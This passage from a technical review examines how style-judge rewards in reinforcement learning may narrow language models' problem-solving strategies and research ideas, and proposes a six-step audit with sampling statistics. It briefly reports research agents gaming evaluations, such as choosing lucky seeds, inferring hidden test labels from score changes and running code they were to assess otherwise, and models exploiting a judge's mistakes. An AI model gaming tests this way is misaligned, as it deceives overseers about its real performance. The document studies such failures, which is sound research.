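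A style judge could cause the same kind of failure by steering an agent toward one well-regarded approach that the agent couldn't get to run, even if that approach were the best in principle. Training on outcomes can cause the opposite problem, as in the earlier experiment where a model's research ideas converged on simple changes that nearly always ran.

The benefit of diversity also varies between tasks. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tested three research agents on eight machine learning problems and measured how much the code differed between an agent's successive attempts. Greater diversity correlated with better results on five problems, most strongly on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing its performance on earlier ones), where the correlation was 0.84. The correlations for causal estimation and privacy were slightly negative and could easily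 be due to chance.

The agent Claude Code had the lowest diversity and generally weaker results, but stopping early could explain both, since it completed only 7% of its assigned steps on average. The most successful combination, The AI Scientist with Gemini 2.5 Pro, was less diverse than the same agent with GPT-5. Zou and colleagues therefore conclude that diversity isn't decisive when the underlying models differ in ability.

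### The kinds of ideas that models leave out

A comparison among AI agents can't reveal strategies that all of them neglect. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* compares AI ideas with human ones, drawn from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired it. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

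| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across seven kinds of motivation (maximum 1) | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Evenness across seven kinds of method (maximum 1) | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |

In a closer analysis of two of the models, the human ideas changed one specific part of an existing method more often than the models' ideas did. Replacing a component was the main change in 9.1% of human ideas and 0.9% of the models' ideas. Giving models summaries of the full papers didn't make their ideas more like the human ones.

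Nobody carried out the AI ideas, so the comparison can't show that they were worse. The human ideas had at least led to published papers, which suggests that the models neglect some kinds of idea that can succeed. The comparison is also uneven. The human ideas come from thousands of research teams and each set of AI ideas comes from one model, so part of the variety in the human ideas comes from differences between people.

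*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a similar gap in methods. AI proposals were far more likely to share a human paper's problem or motivation than its approach, which they almost never matched. A judge that rewards well-motivated proposals may not detect this gap.

More reasoning doesn't reliably widen the range of ideas. In the 11,683-paper comparison, turning on extended reasoning raised the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 49.7% to 71.1% for one model and from 52.2% to 59.1% for another. But *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* reports that more reasoning made ideas on the same keyword 13% to 36% more different from each other. That study used more capable models and measured differences between texts, which can grow even if the ideas all follow the same general pattern.

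### When a wider search helps

A wider search has more to add when the usual strategy is far from the best available, as the human-tuned methods were in the weak-to-strong study, or when the agent can't get that strategy to run. But the agent must be able to carry out the alternatives. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) found that giving research agents extra ideas, from people or from AI, didn't consistently improve their results.

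The chance of finding a better method also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a rare strategy beats the usual one in 10% of the attempts that use it, and an agent uses it in a fraction s of its attempts. The chance that the rare strategy beats the usual one at least once in N independent attempts is then 1 − (1 − 0.1s)^N.

| Share of attempts using the rare strategy | 15 attempts | 150 attempts | 1,500 attempts |
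|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 20% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, making the strategy ten times rarer has about the same effect as making a tenth as many attempts. A developer with a large budget can therefore tolerate a much narrower search, provided the strategy doesn't disappear. The calculation also requires that the agent recognise a success, which depends on the quality of the feedback.

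Even a large search can settle on the wrong method if the feedback is poor. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related ones. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three larger teams, which trained and scored 453 methods in total, and again almost none of the gains carried over.

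A wide search may also find more ways to cheat. Wen and colleagues saw agents pick lucky random seeds, work out hidden test labels from changes in their score, and run code they were supposed to assess by other means. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Methods that don't cheat can also do worse outside the test. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on production data with Claude Sonnet 4, the result improved by only half a point, which was within the noise.

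Feedback that explains a failure can keep a search from discarding unusual methods. If training breaks down because of a bad setting, a search that uses only the final score may abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the training logs can correct the setting and try again. In preliminary development runs, Wen and colleagues found such agents more promising than an evolutionary search that favoured neglected directions but judged each idea only by its score.

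## Tests that would reveal missed effective approaches

A developer can't learn from accuracy scores whether a style reward has made a model stop trying methods that work, because a model can become more accurate while losing strategies. A useful test needs a reliable way to count strategies, comparison models trained without the style reward, and problems on which the lost strategy would have changed the result. Researchers have published methods for several parts of this test, but nobody appears to have combined them to evaluate a style reward.

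### Counting strategies instead of wordings

The measures of variety that are easiest to compute compare the texts of solutions. Lee and colleagues tested five of them. Two are based on shared words and phrases, one compares numerical representations of meaning, and one counts distinct equations. The most elaborate uses a language model to split each solution into steps, then compares the meanings of the steps.

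In each trial, a metric scored two sets of four correct solutions to the same problem, and one set contained one more strategy than the other. The metrics generally scored the more varied set higher when the sets contained one and two strategies, but they did much worse with two and three, or three and four. Audits often need these finer comparisons because training may remove one of several strategies.

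The errors arise partly because correct solutions restate the same conditions and begin with similar steps, whatever method they use. On the median problem, about 61% of their wording overlapped. Rewording causes the opposite error. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic equation but arranged the algebra differently. The metrics rated them as further apart than two solutions that used different methods in similar notation.

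Lee and colleagues therefore had a language model, here called the counting judge, sort the solutions by strategy. They gave it a definition of a strategy and a list of differences to ignore, such as notation and the order of steps, and told it to merge groups when in doubt. On the 80 pairs of solutions described earlier, the human annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed with the final human labels 85% of the time. About half of the pairs shared a strategy by design, so random labels would agree 50% of the time.

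These averages combine subjects with very different results. The annotators agreed on 91% of the algebra pairs but only 67% of those in geometry and in counting and probability. GPT-5.2 disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed. Its other 10 disagreements must have been on the 16 disputed pairs, where it did no better than guessing. A developer working on anything less standardised than school algebra should repeat the check with people who know the field.

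The instruction to merge when in doubt prevents false discoveries, but it can also hide real ones. If a solution contains a subtle new idea, the counting judge may count it as the familiar method it most resembles.

### Choosing the counting judge

The judge that counts strategies should be one that was not used in training, because the trained model may have learned to exploit the style judge's mistakes, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with rewards for distinct strategies. If the style judge accepts a heading such as "A geometric view" without checking the argument below it, it will probably make the same mistake when counting strategies.

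Models from the same family may share weaknesses. Hu and colleagues trained their models with a judge from the same family, so the best judge to do the counting for their models would come from another developer.

Having two judges count the strategies also helps, because a small difference between models is weak evidence unless it appears in both judges' counts. Lee and colleagues trained one model with a bonus for distinct equations. GPT-5.2 counted slightly more strategies for that model than for the GRPO model, while Claude Sonnet 5 counted slightly fewer (1.71 against 1.79).

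Even an independent judge can report a drop in the number of strategies when there is none. A style reward may make a model's notation more uniform. If the judge sometimes counts one strategy as two because the notation differs, it will make this mistake less often with the trained model, and its count will fall even though the strategies are the same.

To reduce this problem, a developer can have another model rewrite every solution in a common style before the count, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas. People should also label a sample of solutions from each trained model without knowing which model wrote them. Lee and colleagues' human check used only solutions from base models, so it doesn't show how well the judge labels solutions from models trained to write in a style that another judge rates highly.

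### An audit in six steps

| Step | What it can show | Use in published work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare four models | How much of a loss comes from the judge's preferences | Outcome-only comparisons and placebo signals used; shuffled style scores are a proposal |
| 2. Measure coverage, entropy and pass@k | Whether strategies have become rare | Used, but not to test a style reward |
| 3. Test problems that need a disliked strategy | Whether the loss costs solutions | Proposal; labelled tasks exist |
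| 4. Name the strategy in the prompt | Whether the model can still use it | Used with outcome reward |
| 5. Reword the strategy and rescore it | Whether low scores come from wording or method | Used for research ideas; proposal for strategies |
| 6. Carry out low-rated ideas | How much value the judge discards | Proposal; related studies have carried out other samples of ideas |

### Step 1: Compare four models

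The audit starts with the reference model and three copies of it. One copy trains on outcome reward alone, a second on outcome and style rewards, and a third on outcome reward plus shuffled style scores, the control proposed earlier.

Within each group, the training program should shuffle the judge's scores separately for right and wrong rollouts. Correct solutions may read better on average, and shuffling the whole group together would remove this useful link between score and correctness along with the judge's preference between methods.

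Suppose coverage is 2.3 strategies in the reference model, 1.8 after outcome training, 1.7 with shuffled scores and 1.4 with real scores. Outcome reward would then account for a loss of 0.5, the extra noise for 0.1 and the judge's preferences for 0.3. If shuffled scores caused as much loss as real ones, a different judge would probably not help, and the developer would do better to reduce the noise, for example by changing how GRPO scales small differences.

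The shuffled version is necessary because meaningless rewards alone can change a model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems with random rewards. In one experiment, a version that started at 13.5% accuracy gained an average of 13.7 percentage points over 16 runs, and its best run reached 57%. An earlier version of the model, trained on the same rollouts and random rewards, gained only 2.9 points. The effect could be smaller in the audit, where the model would receive a real outcome reward along with the shuffled scores.

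The closest published version of this control is in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which trained agents with GRPO and an additional prediction task. Two runs with that task's correct answers shuffled still scored 81.4 and 67.9, compared with 48.6 for a control run with extra training compute. Without the shuffled runs, readers could easily have credited the improvement to the content of the prediction task.

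Results also varied between runs in both studies. Lee and colleagues' repeat runs had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 strategies. With that much variation, a developer needs about six runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 strategies at the usual 5% significance level, and about 17 of each kind to detect a difference of 0.1. Training accounts for most of the expense, since counting strategies on 150 problems cost Lee and colleagues only about $7 per model.

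This comparison covers only one style judge at one weight, and it can't reveal the loss of a strategy that none of the four models uses.

### Step 2: Measure the range of strategies

To estimate approach coverage, the developer samples M correct solutions to a problem and has the counting judge sort them. If nᵢ of them use strategy i, the estimate is

cov@N = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the chance that a random selection of N solutions includes strategy i. Lee and colleagues used M = 64 where a model produced that many correct solutions, and N = 16.

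With 60 solutions by algebra, three by geometry and one by calculus, the terms are 1, 0.58 and 0.25, so coverage is 1.83. If the model stopped using calculus, coverage would fall by only 0.25. Such a small drop could easily go unnoticed in an average over many problems, so the developer should also report which strategies disappeared.

Comparing a model's solutions with a list of known methods shows which methods it missed. For one competition problem, Hu and colleagues found four methods in human solutions. The reference model used one of them in 32 attempts and their trained model used three, but neither used dynamic programming. Counting the methods alone would have shown the improvement but not which method was still missing.

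Tests should measure entropy over a model's strategies rather than its words. Hu and colleagues tracked token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next small piece of text. This entropy fell during GRPO training and stayed higher with their method. A style reward that taught a model standard phrasing could lower token entropy without removing any strategy.

Counting an agent's actions can mislead in a similar way, because an agent can use new search terms while following an old plan. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 83.9% of the distinct search sequences agents made after reinforcement learning were absent from all of the base model's attempts at the same problem. The paper nevertheless concludes that training mostly shifted the agent among strategies it already had.

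Pass@k doesn't require a judge to count strategies, but k has to be large. Suppose a strategy works half the time on a problem that nothing else solves, and its share of attempts falls from 5% to 0.1%. Pass@8 falls from 18% to 0.4%, and pass@256 falls from 99.8% to 12%. With 10,000 attempts, both models would almost certainly solve the problem. The developer should therefore report the whole pass@k curve, which helps to distinguish a rare strategy from one that is gone.

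The developer needs all three measures, because coverage and entropy can be distorted if the model's written account of its approach is misleading, and pass@k doesn't detect the loss of a strategy when the remaining strategies solve the same problems.

### How many samples are enough

If a strategy has a share p of a model's attempts, the chance of never seeing it in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with no sightings at 95% confidence:

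p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Attempts without a sighting | Largest plausible share of the strategy |
|---|---|
| 32 | 9% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixty attempts in which a strategy never appears are therefore enough to conclude that its share is below about 5%, but not to tell whether it is 4% or 0.1%. That difference matters to a developer who plans to sample heavily, because in 1,000 attempts a strategy with a 4% share will almost certainly appear, while one with a 0.1% share has a 63% chance.

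These limits apply to a single problem. If the strategy never appears in 30 attempts at each of 100 problems, the 3,000 attempts show only that its average share across those problems is below 0.1%. It could still make up nearly 10% of the attempts at one problem, perhaps the only one where it is useful.

Errors by the counting judge increase the number of samples needed. If the judge recognises a strategy in only 85% of the solutions that use it, the limit after 60 attempts rises from 5% to about 6%. False sightings are a bigger problem for rare strategies. If the judge wrongly reports a strategy in 1% of other solutions, 3,000 attempts will produce about 30 false sightings and only three real ones for a strategy with a 0.1% share. People should therefore check every reported sighting of a rare strategy.

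Checking many strategies at once also takes more samples. A developer who checks 20 strategies at 95% confidence each should expect about one wrong limit in the worst case. For 95% confidence in all 20 limits together, the rule becomes 6/n, so getting an upper limit of 5% on every strategy's rate takes about 120 attempts.

### Step 3: Include problems that need the disliked strategy

Problems that only a low-rated strategy can solve would give the most direct evidence of harm. If the model trained on outcome reward alone and the model trained on shuffled scores both solve these problems at large k, but the style-trained model does not, the style reward has probably made it miss an effective approach. If every trained model fails where the reference model succeeded, outcome reward is the more likely cause. If the style-trained model succeeds, the developer should check whether it used the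 expected strategy or found another.

Lee and colleagues' method of selecting problems could help find suitable cases. They had GPT-5.2 suggest four plans for each problem, had a smaller model try each plan eight times, and kept problems with at least three distinct plans that worked. An audit could instead keep problems where exactly one plan worked and the style judge rates that plan low. A plan that fails all eight attempts could still have a success rate of about 30%, so the developer would have to retry the failed plans many more times.

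Artificial tasks offer more control. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) built a benchmark with six types of task, including sorting, linear equations and finding a path across a grid. Each type has three labelled strategies, and a program checks the written steps and identifies the strategy. To add 3, 7, 2 and 8, for example, a model can work from left to right or add the numbers in pairs.

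All the listed strategies reach the same answer, so the tasks would have to change for this test. In the grid task, a model can move right first, move down first, or alternate between the two, starting with right. Adding a wall immediately to the right of the starting square would block the right-first and alternating strategies, leaving only the down-first route.

A developer could train a model on open grids, using a style score that is lower for down-first solutions, and then test it on grids with the wall. The reference model would need some earlier training on walls so that it could interpret the new problems. This would test whether narrowing on easy problems spreads to hard ones, the concern raised earlier.

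Altabaa and Lafferty didn't test reinforcement learning, and their tasks have short, mechanical solutions. A clear loss on such tasks would show that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it operates in research or advanced mathematics. Such a test also covers only strategies its designer knows.

### Step 4: Name the missing strategy in the prompt

When a strategy has disappeared, the developer can ask the model to use it by name. The table gives invented results for a strategy that the reference model used in 5% of its attempts when not asked to and in 80% when asked.

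| Share without a prompt | Share when named | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | The model can still use the strategy but no longer chooses it |
| 0% | 10% | The model has lost much of the ability, or no longer follows the instruction |
| 70% | 85% | The strategy has become the model's usual choice |

The developer should also compare how often the prompted attempts succeed. A model may follow the instruction but carry out the method badly, which would also be a loss of ability.

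In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) used such prompts with Qwen2.5 models. They found candidate strategies by grouping solutions by the models' internal representations of them, and kept the five out of seven that the models reliably followed on request. A short instruction was 88% as effective at changing the strategy as a full worked example. Placebo instructions had almost no effect, so the effect depended on the strategy named in the prompt, not just on the added text.

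Among problems where every initial attempt had failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more than making the same number of extra attempts in the usual way, so the failures were partly due to the choice of strategy. A developer who doesn't know which alternative is best would gain less from switching.

Cui and colleagues also tracked the strategies during ordinary outcome training. The models began to use some strategies without being asked, but others became harder to elicit by prompt before the models had adopted them. Since strategies can become harder to elicit even without a style judge, the developer needs to give the same prompts to the outcome-only model before attributing the difficulty to the style reward.

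Prompts can also reveal too much of the solution. An instruction to find the distance from the origin to the line x + y = 4 nearly solves the sum-of-squares problem, so a good result might come from the hint rather than an ability the model kept through training. Even if the model does use a strategy when asked, users who don't know to ask for it still won't get it.

### Step 5: Reword the strategy and rescore it

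Rewording solutions can show whether the style judge gives a strategy low scores because of the strategy itself or because of how the solutions are worded. The developer takes correct solutions that use the strategy, has a separate model rewrite them in the style the judge favours, and scores them again. Solutions that use a favoured strategy should also be rewritten and rescored, because rewriting may raise every score.

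For example, rewriting may raise geometry's score from 0.5 to 0.85 and algebra's from 0.9 to 0.92. Most of the original 0.4 gap would then be due to wording. If geometry's score instead stayed near 0.5, that would be due to the method.

Ji and colleagues reworded research ideas in a similar way but didn't compare strategies. Some of their rewrites accidentally changed an idea's substance, so people should check that the rewritten solutions still use the original method.

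The developer should also score the reference model's own attempts, because a successful rewrite doesn't guarantee that the trained model will produce the same wording. Before any training, the developer can use these scores in the earlier formula to make a rough forecast of a strategy's share after training. The forecast can be far too low if the sample misses the strategy's best write-ups. If one write-up in 100 scores well, a sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none of them.

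### Step 6: Carry out ideas that the judge rated low

The earlier steps can show that a strategy has become rare, but for research ideas the developer also needs to know whether the missing ideas would have worked. The simplest way to find out is to carry out random samples of low-rated and high-rated ideas on the same budget. If both groups succeed equally often, the judge's ratings do little to predict success. If the low-rated ideas rarely work, the style reward may be saving effort.

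The ideas should come from the reference model or the outcome-only model, because the style-trained model may no longer propose the ones that matter. The low-rated ideas must also be chosen at random, because if people pick the ones that look promising, the result will depend on their taste as well as the judge's.

By the same rule for sample sizes, if none of 60 randomly chosen low-rated ideas beats the current best method, at most about 5% of such ideas would. That could still be 50 good ideas out of 1,000. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of 60 would have a 70% chance of containing at least one. The developer should repeat any apparent success and test it on new data, since the best of 60 results may be partly due to luck.

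Testing such a sample is practical for some kinds of research. Under Chen and colleagues' limit of about 30 minutes per method, 60 methods would take about 30 GPU-hours, plus the work of writing the code. But at the pace of the human researchers in Si and colleagues' follow-up study, 60 ideas would take more than 6,000 hours.

Quick trials can still underestimate the value being discarded, because an unfamiliar method may fail only through poor implementation or settings.

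### Strategies that no evaluator has thought of

Developers can only name a strategy in a prompt, or build a problem around it, if they know the strategy exists. Pass@k partly avoids this limit because it shows when the style-trained model can no longer solve a problem that the reference model solves, even if nobody has identified the reference model's method.

Cui and colleagues find groups in a model's internal representations, so they don't need a complete list of strategies. Altabaa and Lafferty trained a model with an added control variable and no strategy labels. After training, different values of the variable corresponded to different strategies, and a value taken from one problem tended to produce the same strategy on a related one. A developer could use either method to find candidate strategies in the reference model, then check whether they still appear after style training. But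 both methods find only strategies that the reference model already uses.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) look for ideas outside a model's usual proposals. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into short statements about methods and grouped these into 273 recurring building blocks. One model learned which blocks tend to appear together in a paper, a property they call coherence. Another learned which blocks belong together in researchers' past work, and used this to estimate whether any existing community is likely to propose a combination, a property they call availability.

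The method ranks combinations of three blocks by

(1 − w) × coherence + w × unavailability,

with both scores put on a common scale. A higher weight w moves the search further from what researchers would be likely to propose. A language model then writes each selected combination up as a research idea.

Artiles and colleagues tested the rankings by building them only from papers published before 2025, then checking which combinations appeared in 2025 papers. With w = 0, the top 10,000 of 1.14 million combinations included 762 of the 2,424 that later appeared, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 were strictly new, meaning that no earlier paper in the collection had used all three blocks together. With w = 0.4, the top 10,000 included only 453 combinations that later appeared, but 40 of them were strictly new, about three times as many as expected by chance. With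 w = 0.9, it included none that later appeared. Very unusual ideas may take more than a year to appear, or many of them may not be worth pursuing.

An automated research system also carried out 40 ideas, ten from each of four sources. GPT-5.5 compared the resulting reports and ranked those based on the alien-space method's ideas highest on average, ahead of those based on ideas from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and well ahead of those based on random combinations. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.5's ranking of the reports doesn't measure how well the methods worked.

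A developer could use the coherence and availability scores to test whether the style judge rates familiar ideas higher, without anyone having to invent unfamiliar ones, though nobody appears to have tried this. The developer would choose pairs of combinations with similar coherence but different availability, have one model write them all up in the same style, and give them to the judge. If the less available ideas consistently scored lower, training on that judge would probably discourage unfamiliar strategies. The developer could then use a random sample of those low-rated ideas in step 6.

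The method can find missing strategies only by recombining concepts from published papers. Its estimate of availability leaves out what researchers know but haven't published. Ten people evaluated the ideas, writing 40 reviews in total. Two authors co-founded the company that funded the work, and that company sells tools for finding research ideas.

The audit would miss a strategy if its parts appeared in no paper and neither the reference model nor any of the trained models ever tried it.
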